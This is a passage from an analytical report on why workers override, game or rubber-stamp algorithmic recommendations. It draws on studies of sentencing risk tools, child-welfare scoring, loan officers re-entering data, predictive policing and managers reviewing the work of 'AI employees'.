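Not all of this neglect counts as informal override, because some judges had never noticed the text box and others ordered a report for every trial case anyway. Pruss does not report how many judges saw the label and silently dismissed it, so her study is better evidence of why the instrument had no effect than of how often judges overrode it.

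### Who was responsible for reaching the judges

The Pennsylvania case seems at first to count against the ownership explanation, because judges ignored the instrument even though a named public body ran it, held hearings about it and revised it in response to criticism.

However, the Commission does not pass all four tests of ownership. It is an organisation, and Pruss identifies no official who answered for the instrument once it was in use. The Commission could revise the instrument, but its staff said the law required them to implement one, so they could hardly have withdrawn it.

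The Commission had also undertaken to inform judges through six months of training from January 2020, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed the campaign. The recommendation still appeared automatically on the guideline form, which one judge called "the world's least user-friendly form". Pruss mentions nobody whose job was to check whether judges had noticed the recommendation. An owner with time to visit a few courthouses would have found the problem within weeks.

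Better publicity might not have changed what judges did. Four of the judges were knowledgeable advocates of other risk assessment tools, but had found no use for the Commission's label. Only one of them claimed to consult the Commission's instrument regularly, and it had never changed that judge's decisions about reports. Another, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the more detailed Ohio tool that the county's probation department already used. Four people are a small sample, but they are the study's best evidence for poor fit, because neither ignorance nor hostility to such tools explains their behaviour.

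The Commission's revisions also show that answering objections can make a recommendation fit its users' work less well. The Commission removed the risk score after the public objected to it, which left judges with two words. Activists still regarded the weakened instrument as a win. An owner who answered mainly to judges might have kept the score, and the judges might then have used it in ways activists feared. An owner would therefore not guarantee a better fit for users, since other people may also have legitimate objections.

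### Altered scores in child welfare

The caseworkers in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) had to use their instrument, whereas Pennsylvania's judges could ignore theirs without penalty. The two-year study took place at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child welfare services for the state. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers then interviewed 20 staff members.

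The state requires the agency to use an algorithm called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). It began as a 104-item assessment that helped professionals share information about a child. Policymakers later repurposed the answers to produce three outputs: the mental health services a child should receive, the level of foster home the child needs (from 1 to 5), and the amount the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months.

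The algorithm uses a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, which can be the wrong period. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. Staff knew the crisis was coming but had no way to enter this information, so they edited the scores in advance. A clinical therapist also pointed out that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to face their trauma, and that the algorithm cannot distinguish this from an ordinary decline.

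Other recommendations were impossible to follow. The algorithm might call for a residential care centre when the centres had few openings. Staff then manipulated the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home, even if the home was poorly equipped for the child's needs. Like Ruth's re-entry of the back pay, this was an informal override made by changing the inputs. Anyone who later looked up the case would find a recommendation that matched the placement.

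Saxena and Guha call this repair work, meaning the extra labour staff do to restore a process an algorithm has disrupted. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to change the scores without raising suspicion. A programme director rejected the idea that caseworkers were gaming the algorithm, saying that CANS was a policy like any other and that the job of staff was to interpret a policy and "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people".

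Money complicates this view because higher scores brought higher payments. Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs because the basic rate was low and good foster homes were scarce. Some foster parents demanded whatever they had received for the previous child, such as $1,500. The payment rule also fit badly, since it cut the pay of foster parents whose care had helped a child improve. But a caseworker who raises a score because a foster parent insists on it is responding to pressure that a more accurate assessment of the child would not remove. The altered scores also sent some children to therapy they did not need and made the agency's data on children's condition inaccurate.

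The same staff willingly used a simpler tool called 7ei, for "seven essential ingredients". The agency had developed it around the approach to childhood trauma that it taught its caseworkers. In regular meetings, a team discusses and scores seven aspects of a case, such as the child's relationships and the support available to caregivers. The tool tracks how the scores change and does not predict an outcome. If a score falls, the supervisor consults a clinical specialist and the team agrees on what to do. Three quarters of the interviewees said all decisions at the agency started from 7ei.

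This suggests that the caseworkers did not object to algorithms in general, but it does not show that fit alone explains the difference. The agency built 7ei, trained people to use it and set aside time for the meetings. It had no such control over CANS, and could not even download its own case data from the state's system to study its practices. The two tools therefore differed in ownership as well as fit. They also did different jobs, since 7ei set no payments and gave staff fewer specific recommendations to reject.

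Even 7ei was of little use when the decision was outside the team's control. A family might complete every intervention the team had planned, and the district attorney's office might still oppose the child's return because of a parent's criminal history. Saxena and Guha warn that staff might abandon the tool if this happened too often. It would be hard to blame that on a lack of ownership, because the agency would still be supporting the tool.

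### Production planners and bakers

In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared company planners' decisions with the recommendations of their material requirements planning (MRP) software, which calculates which materials a factory needs and when. The planners systematically neglected most of the recommendations, and did so more when the planning problem was more complex.

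These results are hard to explain by poor fit alone, because Fransoo and Wiers chose a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately. But a good model can still lack the latest facts. In *Marrying math and mind*, a review of research on planning systems, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that Fransoo and Wiers considered missing information the main reason for large adjustments, particularly in complex tasks. For instance, if a supplier fails to deliver, a planner who has just spoken to them knows that the proposed schedule is impossible, but the software may not register the failure in time.

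*Action variety of planners* (2005), a study of a chemical plant, found that planners used a wider variety of actions when tasks became more complex and there was no time pressure. This evidence is indirect, but it is more consistent with planners adapting to circumstances than with complexity overwhelming them, so that they fall back on routine and stop reading the proposals. The wider variety does not show that their plans were better than the software's.

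Fransoo and Wiers suggested that planners could change the system's settings instead of its final plans if they received the necessary feedback. A planner who knows that a supplier always delivers two days late could correct the delivery time once rather than rewrite the schedule every week. Somebody would need the authority to approve such changes, which is part of an owner's role.

Frequent corrections can make a system fit the work less well. Azani and colleagues describe a trap in which suppliers keep updating their lead times, the time between an order and its delivery, to avoid penalties. The updates lead to overproduction and excess stock, which prompt planners to intervene again. The planners may be right to complain that the system does not match the factory, but people's earlier interventions are part of the cause.

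People at different ranks also react differently to poor fit. In *Performance effects of using an ERP system for manufacturing planning and control*, Tenhiälä and Helkiö discuss the large integrated software packages that many manufacturers use to run their operations. Managers frustrated by the software's inflexibility often turned to in-house or specialised software. Where managers did not replace the system, their subordinates often began to work around it. If this pattern is general, poor fit explains the frustration, while authority determines whether people replace the system openly or work around it.

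In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed staff. The bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using local and sensory information that the system did not take into account. They also had motives that made little economic sense but were central to their craft. Better data might reduce the overrides based on missing information, but those motivated by craft would remain even if every forecast were perfect, because the bakers' goals differed from the system's.

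Data on both proposals and decisions survived, so the planning study could compare them. This makes it better evidence that staff reject recommendations than that they hide their disagreement.

### Algorithm aversion

A manager might suspect that staff who complain about poor fit simply dislike taking advice from a machine. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person who replaces it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the idea in 2015. They showed that people heavily penalise algorithms for mistakes they forgive in humans, as *Human aversion?* (2025) recounts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions and tolerate little error from an algorithm.

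Aversion of this kind could produce many informal overrides. If Ruth sees the system misread back pay once, she might stop trusting even its good flags. In later experiments, which Azani and colleagues summarise, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output.

More recent research indicates that aversion is weaker and less general than the name suggests. In a 2025 paper summarised in National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people are averse to AI if either condition is not met. Sentencing probably fails the second condition, since about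 half of Pruss's judges complained that the instrument ignored a defendant's humanity. That complaint could equally describe poor fit, so the two explanations overlap when a decision depends on individual circumstances.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants and found that responses to AI were, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to the alternative (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging the alternative would be more favourable than a random person judging AI about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The effect varied widely with the context and with how researchers described the AI. The participants were also responding as consumers, who do not have a caseworker's experience of seeing the same system make the same mistake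 every week.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a higher figure. Members of the general public rejected correct algorithmic advice 45.1 percent of the time, and participants from the US military academy at West Point rejected it 44.4 percent of the time. But the study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, and some participants may have trusted their own wrong answer without being averse to the algorithm.

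The most relevant evidence for workplaces comes from McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*. They combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers corrected poor forecasts more heavily when they came from AI, even when the two kinds of system performed identically. The researchers attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more from AI. However, the system's performance remained the main influence on managers' adjustments, which shrank as it improved. Both explanations therefore seem to apply in forecasting, with fit the more important.

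### Telling aversion from poor fit

The total number of overrides does not show whether people are rejecting recommendations that don't fit their work or have lost faith in the system. Suppose Ruth receives 100 flags. Twenty involve back pay and are wrong, and the other 80 are sound. If she is responding to poor fit, she might reject 18 of the back-pay flags and 2 of the others. If she has lost faith in the system, she might reject a fifth of everything, or 4 of the back-pay flags and 16 of the others. She rejects 20 flags either way, but 18 of those rejections are correct in the first case and only 4 in the second.

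The remedies differ too. Correcting the back-pay fault would remove most of the overrides in the first case. In the second, it might change little until Ruth noticed the improvement and began to trust the system again. To find out which problem it has, the office would need to know which flags she rejected, but it lacks that information when overrides are informal.

Poor fit can also lead to aversion. Saxena and Guha found that repeated conflicts with CANS made caseworkers increasingly distrust algorithmic decisions. Staff who have come to distrust a system may keep bypassing it after it is fixed, although the retailer's managers did respond to improvements.

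People do not reliably report their own motives. Nine of Pruss's judges said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none thought this applied to them. Seven judges said their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'.

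## The view that people bypass recommendations to keep discretion or meet targets

Ruth has a weekly target for clearing flagged claims. An investigation would keep the cleaner's claim open for weeks, and if she used the "disagree" form, it would probably still be open on Friday. A call to the investigator closes it the same afternoon, so she would have a reason to call even if the flag were right.

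According to the interests explanation, staff set recommendations aside to protect something they value, such as their pay, targets, professional standing or freedom from monitoring. Self-interest explains the missing record more easily than poor fit does, because a record would show the manager how Ruth met her target.

If this explanation is right, appointing an owner would change little. In the earlier model, a helpful owner made the recorded override half a minute quicker than the call, but Ruth could easily value one more claim towards the weekly target more than saving that half minute. An owner who examined recorded overrides closely might even lead staff to bypass recommendations in ways that are harder to see.

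### Loan officers who entered the data again

The best evidence comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), a study of all 242,011 consumer loan applications that a major European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The applications came through 5,634 loan officers in more than 1,000 branches.

An officer typed in details such as the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts. The software combined them with a credit bureau score and other data to produce a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not override a rejection or add a personal judgement, but could change the data and request a new rating.

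Officers had good reason to get loans past the cut-off. They could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, which depended on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan past the cut-off earned them about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. The bank ranked officers against each other at least once a week. It also moved each new loan to another unit, so the officer was no longer responsible for it.

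On 1 January 2009, the bank responded to the financial crisis by tightening the cut-off from 14 to 11, but left the officers' targets unchanged. An application with a first rating of 12 would have passed in December and failed in January. Officers rated such applications 1.93 times on average before the change and 2.76 times afterwards. The average hardly changed for applications rated 11 or better, which passed under both rules. After adjustment for differences between customers, loans and officers, applications that failed their first rating were rated roughly 30 percent more times.

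About 35,000 applications failed their first rating. Around 16 percent of those, some 5,600 or 2.3 percent of all applications, ended with a passing one. Some of the changes must have been honest, such as correcting a mistyped salary or adding a forgotten savings account.

Berg and colleagues used loan defaults to test whether officers were correcting mistakes or manipulating ratings. If officers were only correcting mistakes, loans with several entries should have been as safe as other loans with the same final rating. Before 2009, the worst acceptable rating was 14. Among loans with that rating, 12.15 percent of those with more than two entries defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those with one or two. Under the stricter rule, the figures at the new cut-off were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. The difference almost disappeared for loans two notches clear of the cut-off.

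Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had made the new entries quickly, and when the officer had lowered the customer's debts or costs. Debts and costs are the easiest figures to improve, because an officer can leave an item out, whereas extra income needs a supporting document.

Poor fit cannot easily explain these defaults. If officers had been correcting ratings that were too low for good customers, those customers should have repaid at least as reliably as others with the same rating. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), adds that low-performing officers manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year.

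The bank had no officers on a fixed salary for comparison, so its data cannot show what officers would have done without a bonus. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a company that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay as an experiment. Loan originations rose by 31 percent and default rates by 28 percent. Pay evidently changes how officers lend, but these figures don't measure how much of the extra lending involved bypassing a recommendation.

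### Why the log records agreement

One application from the European bank shows how the manipulation becomes invisible. On 4 May 2009, a customer asked for a €4,000 loan. The first entry failed, and the officer made four more over the next 13 minutes. The table compares the first entry with the last.

| | First entry, 4:03 pm | Last entry, 4:16 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,900 | €1,950 |
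| Existing debts | €23,000 | €10,000 |
| Rating (cut-off 11) | 12 | 11 |
| System's output | Reject | Eligible for a loan |
| Kept in the bank's official systems | No | Yes |

The entries in between make an honest correction very unlikely, because the officer had already tried €10,000, which passed, and then €19,000, which failed, before returning to €10,000.

The bank's official systems deleted every entry except the last, so an auditor using them would find one favourable output and one loan, which counts as agreement. Only the deleted entries showed that the officer had got round a rejection.

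The rejection was technically a binding decision rather than a recommendation, and the bank offered no way to record an override. The study is strong evidence that people manipulate inputs when their pay depends on the result, but it can't show whether they would still do so if they could override the result openly.

The researchers could reconstruct the entries because a risk management system had archived them all. Most loan officers did not know about the archive, and the bank's risk managers rarely used it, so the lack of an owner could still be part of the explanation. The bank did check a random sample of loan documents, but an owner whose job included reading the archive could have noticed an applicant's recorded debt falling by €13,000 in 13 minutes.

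### What happens when somebody checks

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss regional banks. Software rated each business from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), using its accounts and the officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. An officer who disagreed with the rating could override it and file a report giving reasons. Officers could also raise a rating by answering the seven questions generously, which left no sign of disagreement, and many ratings were raised this way.

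More than three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, a second employee whose pay did not depend on lending volume. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew a credit officer would check them. The difference was about 0.2 notches on average, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full notch.

Credit officers reversed about one override in six but seldom corrected generous answers to the questions. Experienced loan officers, who had completed more than the median of 22 ratings, raised ratings mainly through the answers, which attracted less attention, while less experienced officers relied more on overrides. In this case, closer checking was associated with more rating inflation.

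This is the closest thing to direct evidence that an owner could make the practice even less visible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The credit officer decided one rating at a time and did not own the model, which an outside company maintained. Most of the banks also required approval for nearly all ratings or for almost none, so differences between banks could explain part of the result. Only one bank had many ratings that required approval and many that did not. The gap there was smaller, and it was statistically uncertain once the researchers controlled for the loan officers' experience and gender.

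Self-interest does not fully explain the Swiss loan officers' upgrades either, since an officer may want to make a loan and also be right about the client. At the two banks with data on defaults, the clients they upgraded defaulted less often than other clients with similar accounts. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, a one-notch upgrade was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower, against an average of 12.5 percent. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to defaults.

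Evidence from China suggests that clear responsibility does make a difference. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, examined reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual loan officers more authority. After the reforms, the bank's internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better. The Swiss and Chinese findings are compatible if officers adjust ratings to get a checker's approval but have a reason to rate accurately when they hold the authority themselves.

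### Discretion in public services

Caseworkers seldom earn commission, but they can still have an interest in keeping control of their work. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, which covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion over how they treat people.

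Lipsky argued that these employees have too many cases and too little time, and that their agencies' goals are often vague or contradictory. To cope, they develop routines such as rationing their attention, simplifying cases, and sometimes favouring the people they are most likely to help successfully. In practice, these routines are the policy that the public experiences. Managers want staff to pursue the agency's goals, whereas staff want enough autonomy to manage their workload. Because managers depend on staff to get the work done and cannot watch every encounter, they can't simply order them to stop using discretion. When managers measure one part of the work, staff tend to shift their effort towards it.

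If Lipsky is right, Ruth may resist the system because the flag tells her how to treat a case she used to judge for herself, and because the log lets her manager see whether she complied. She can avoid both by making a telephone call. Lipsky was writing long before such systems existed. He thought much of this work needs human judgement because people's situations are too complicated for fixed rules, so he did not regard discretion as mere self-protection.

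### Newsrooms, courts and police patrols

Angèle Christin's fieldwork in newsrooms and courts suggests that professionals in both defend their autonomy against software. Shashkevich (2017) reports in *Scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* that editorial managers had traffic software installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to track their own figures. One writer told Christin that looking at them was "kind of stressful". Many court staff questioned the reliability of risk tools because private companies had built some of them for profit.

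Christin calls the gap between what an algorithm is supposed to do and what it does in practice "decoupling". *Algorithms in practice* describes three tactics: foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. The first two can leave no record of disagreement, but open critique makes the disagreement explicit, so it is not an informal override. Not all the reasons people gave her point to self-interest. A former prosecutor, for example, complained that a tool's output was "only as good as the input", which is an argument about poor fit.

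Police officers in Los Angeles had a more direct reason to worry about being watched. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years, mostly in the city's police department. In 2012, the department began using PredPol, software that used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where new ones would happen. Officers started their shifts with maps marked with boxes 500 feet across, and the department encouraged them to spend spare time during the shift in those areas. The department stopped using PredPol in 2020.

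Most patrol officers told Brayne some version of "I already know where the crime's at". One captain usually answered by asking why there was still crime there after the officer had spent ten years on the beat. Brayne suggests that officers feared the software would devalue their local knowledge. They also believed it placed them under closer surveillance.

Every patrol car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the department left the devices off because union representatives objected. Officers instead typed in their locations and reported how many minutes they had spent in the boxes. An officer could therefore have ignored a prediction and left a record of following it. This is evidence of motive and opportunity, but it does not prove that officers misreported their time. Some officers took the predictions seriously. One sergeant drove to a box in an area he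 didn't think of as high-crime, because its location seemed odd and he wanted to see what was going on. In March 2015, after long negotiations, the department switched the devices on in one of its four regional bureaus.

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) compared fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. In both places, staff resented the algorithms because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it was less accountable. If so, another layer of oversight could move it again.

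Interests can also lead people to follow a recommendation. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts about pretrial hearings. The judges had heavy caseloads and faced public scrutiny, and the law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. They cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cited only high scores would look like a regular user of the tool to anyone reading the transcripts, because the low scores the judge rejected would not appear there.

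### Discretion that the organisation intended

Much of the discretion in these cases is lawful, and organisations often want staff to use it. Risk tools advise judges, who remain responsible for the decision. The Los Angeles police let officers decide what to do inside a box and how long to stay. The Swiss banks put the seven questions into their ratings so that loan officers could contribute what the accounts did not show. It would be unfair to describe a judge who disregards a score as protecting a privilege, because the judge may be doing the job.

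The objection defends rejecting recommendations better than it defends leaving no record. Virginia's pretrial officers also have discretion, and they write a justification for the court when they use it. Discretion to decide a case does not include permission to disguise how it was decided. Where no rule requires a record, however, the lack of one is weak evidence of motive, so most of the unused risk scores in Christin's courts are poor evidence for the interests explanation.

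The European bank is a better case because it had deliberately removed its officers' discretion over rejections. They were allowed to correct the data, but their job could not reasonably have included entering different debt figures until one passed.

An override can also be both self-interested and good judgement. Ruth's call brings her closer to her target and gets the cleaner paid. The child welfare caseworkers in Wisconsin raised scores to keep foster parents, which helped the agency fill places and sometimes helped the child. Knowing only that these people benefited from an override is not enough to tell whether they would have made it without that benefit.

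### Telling interests from the other explanations

Whether overrides clustered just below a threshold suggest self-interest depends on which threshold it is. Even a loan officer who sincerely believed in a customer would re-enter the data mainly when the customer had just failed the cut-off, because a new rating would rarely change the decision in other cases. The jump in entries at the cut-off is therefore consistent with both self-interest and a rating that fits the customer poorly, so the default rates are important for telling the two apart.

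A threshold in the employee's own pay is a better test because it has nothing to do with the merits of the case. Suppose the benefits office pays a bonus to caseworkers who clear 100 claims in a month. On the last afternoon, Ruth has cleared 97, and two colleagues have cleared 70 and 104. Each opens ten flagged claims, two of which involve back pay. If the bonus drives the overrides, Ruth will clear three claims by telephone and stop, while her colleagues will have no reason to override any. If poor fit is the cause, all three will reject the two back-pay flags. If they telephone because nobody answers the form, all three will telephone about whichever claims they doubt, however close they are to the bonus.

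The year-end manipulation by low-performing officers is evidence of this kind. An earlier result, from the 2013 paper, is less convincing. Officers who had made few successful loans over the previous three months used more entries per application, but the link disappeared in comparisons of the same officer at different times. It may therefore reflect lasting differences between officers rather than the pressure of a bad quarter.

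Improving the system would also help to separate the explanations. If distrust begins with visible errors, better predictions should reduce it. The retailer's managers adjusted forecasts less when the forecasts improved, as expected if poor fit had caused the adjustments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a threat to people's agency or power as another source of algorithm aversion. A police officer who fears that software will make local knowledge worthless has more to fear from accurate software, so better predictions might not reduce the officer's resistance and could even increase it.

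The most direct test would be to change the pay and nothing else. The interests explanation predicts that Ruth would make fewer calls if her office dropped its weekly target without correcting the back-pay fault or appointing an owner. The other two explanations predict no change. Berg and colleagues recommend that banks either correct skewed incentives or set up reliable procedures to detect misreported data. A bank that tried each remedy at different branches could find out whether changing pay reduces manipulation more than having somebody read the archive.

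## Whether missing ownership leads to bypassing or to unexamined approval

When nobody in the office is responsible for the flags, Ruth has a reason to telephone the investigator. But she might instead assume that any mistake is the supplier's or the analyst's, press "accept" and open the next claim.

The ownership explanation therefore has to account for when staff bypass a recommendation and when they approve it without checking. It assumes that the decision still carries the user's name. Ruth has more reason to look closely at the flag if she will be held responsible for a wrong decision than if she expects someone else to be. When she looks less closely, she is less likely to notice a mistake that would give her reason to bypass the recommendation.

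### Managers checking the work of an "AI employee"

The closest experimental evidence concerns managers who review documents. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Twenty-three percent said their organisation listed AI agents (software that can carry out tasks by itself) on its organisation chart or a similar chart.

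About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The human resources managers read job descriptions and the finance managers read budgets. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the documents came from an AI tool they had used. They told another that the documents came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. All three groups received the same documents.

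The main measure of checking was the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall, the share of the errors that the manager caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a manager who catches four of ten errors and wrongly flags two correct passages has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.5.

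Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart, the label lowered F1 scores by 7 points (16 percent) and raised requests for further review by 22 points (44 percent). It also led these managers to assign less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI system. The table gives the estimates for this subgroup.

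| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for further review when a needless request had a cost | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

These managers did not respond the same way to the human Alex, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the result. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

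The lower scores suggest that people check less when an error seems to belong to someone else. But more of the managers also asked for another reviewer, which neither approves a recommendation nor bypasses it. Wiles described this as "kicking it down the road" in an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

Under the experiment's rules, managers may have had good reason to ask for a second review. Those who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers in the subgroup caught only 37 percent of errors on average even when they thought a tool had written the drafts, so asking for help was usually the right choice. The "AI employee" label also made their requests match their performance more often, by about 17 points, so some of them may have known that they had checked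 badly.

Whether passing work on helps depends on who receives it. In Ruth's office, a claim sent up to her manager would reach someone who assumes the analyst has already checked the scores.

The managers had nobody to telephone and no data to re-enter, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have used a parallel channel. It also did not remove the owner, because the managers remained responsible for signing off the documents and the label changed only how responsible they felt.

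### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but they could not randomly assign managers to organisations that put AI agents on a chart. Those organisations were larger than the rest, and more of them were in technology. Their respondents were also more junior, as 43 percent were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30 percent elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could account for the pattern and found that none did, but they did not report the same check for seniority. Junior managers may be more used to sending work upwards, which could explain some of the extra requests for review.

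The subgroup was also small. If it made up 23 percent of the 813 participants, it had about 187 members, or roughly 62 for each label. The F1 score was available for only 713 participants. The label's effect on the score was 8.4 points worse in the subgroup than among other managers, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the true difference could be large or almost nothing. The evidence for more requests is stronger, with an interval of about 8 to 42 points. The difference in how managers assigned responsibility was significant only at the 10 percent level.

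When a study finds an effect in one subgroup but not on average, readers have to ask how the researchers chose that subgroup, because if they test enough subgroups, one will probably show an effect by chance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment in advance, including its measures of error detection and requests for review, but the March draft does not say whether the team also registered the division by organisation chart. The researchers do have a theoretical reason for the division, since the idea of an AI employee is more believable to someone whose company has one.

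The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had used it to draft the budgets themselves. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the budgets and had been on their team for six months. A manager might check a familiar assistant's work less carefully whatever its title. This does not explain why only the subgroup responded, but it makes the response harder to attribute to the word "employee".

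Accounts of the study also give different figures. The March draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary, gives the 16 percent fall, and HRD repeats it from a July version subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. But *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) gives the same figure and presents it as a result for managers in general. The figures probably differ because they use different measures. In the March draft, the share of errors the subgroup caught fell from 37 to about 30 percent, a relative fall of 19 percent, whereas the 16 percent figure also accounts for false alarms.

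The result seems to conflict with the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people held an employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI system. But those experiments compared an AI teammate with a human one, whereas the fall in responsibility here comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, managers outside the subgroup assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility for the AI employee's work than for the human employee's. This difference is in the same direction as the lending result but was not statistically significant. People may feel most responsible for a tool's output, less for an AI colleague's and least for another person's.

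### More decisions than anyone can check

A user who feels fully responsible may still approve recommendations without checking them because there are too many. In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar make this argument about software companies where AI agents write code and a person must approve each change. They take the title phrase from research on hospitals where nobody had claimed the job of monitoring AI models, but define it more strictly as a situation where a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

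The argument compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a person can properly check in that time. When G is no greater than H, the person can understand each decision before approving it. When G is far above H, approval becomes what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review, in which the person still signs off but relies on indirect evidence that all is well, such as a message that the automated tests have passed.

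Suppose Ruth's office gives her 200 flagged claims a day. A proper check takes 12 minutes, so she can do 40 in an eight-hour day, and G/H = 200/40 = 5. If she divides her time equally, each claim gets 2.4 minutes, a fifth of the time a proper check takes. If she checks 40 properly, she decides the other 160, or 80 percent, without a proper check.

If 5 percent of the flags are wrong, she receives ten wrong flags a day. If she chose her 40 claims at random, she would catch two of the ten on average, and the other eight would go through under her name.

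More automated checking may not help. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that each extra test gives reviewers another reassuring signal but no extra time, so they look at the signals and spend less time on the code. The supplier of Ruth's system might add green ticks for a confirmed identity, a matching address and a complete form. All three could be correct for the hospital cleaner without showing that the March income was back pay. With only 2.4 minutes for the claim, Ruth might look at the ticks and never open the payslips.

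Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they offer no data for it. They limit it to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, and to organisations that put speed before depth and require a person to approve each decision. Within those limits, it is hard to dispute that some decisions will not be properly checked if checking them all takes more time than people have.

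Their stronger claim, that checking collapses once G passes some multiple of H instead of declining gradually, is less convincing because people can choose what to check. Ruth might recognise a tripled income at a glance and spend her time on such claims. If the 40 claims she checked included six of the ten wrong flags, only four would get through. Her checking would be incomplete, but it would still affect her decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar could rightly reply that she still can't answer for the 160 claims she did not examine, but that concerns her responsibility, not how many errors she catches.

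A heavy workload makes people examine fewer recommendations, while the design of the screen affects whether they accept or reject the ones they don't examine. For the Singapore doctors, who dismissed most catheter alerts within three seconds, dismissing the alert was the quickest way to continue. In code review, the quickest way to continue is to approve.

### When accountability makes people check

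Making staff answer for errors may not stop them from approving recommendations unexamined, even if they do so because errors seem to be someone else's responsibility. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions.

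People who expect to explain a decision tend to shift towards their audience's view if they know it. If they learn only afterwards that they must explain it, they tend to defend what they did. Ruth's manager watches a dashboard and clearly likes high agreement with the flags, so answering to that manager would encourage her to follow them, or appear to. An official who asked her to explain a random sample of claims, including ones where she agreed with the flag, would give her a better reason to check.

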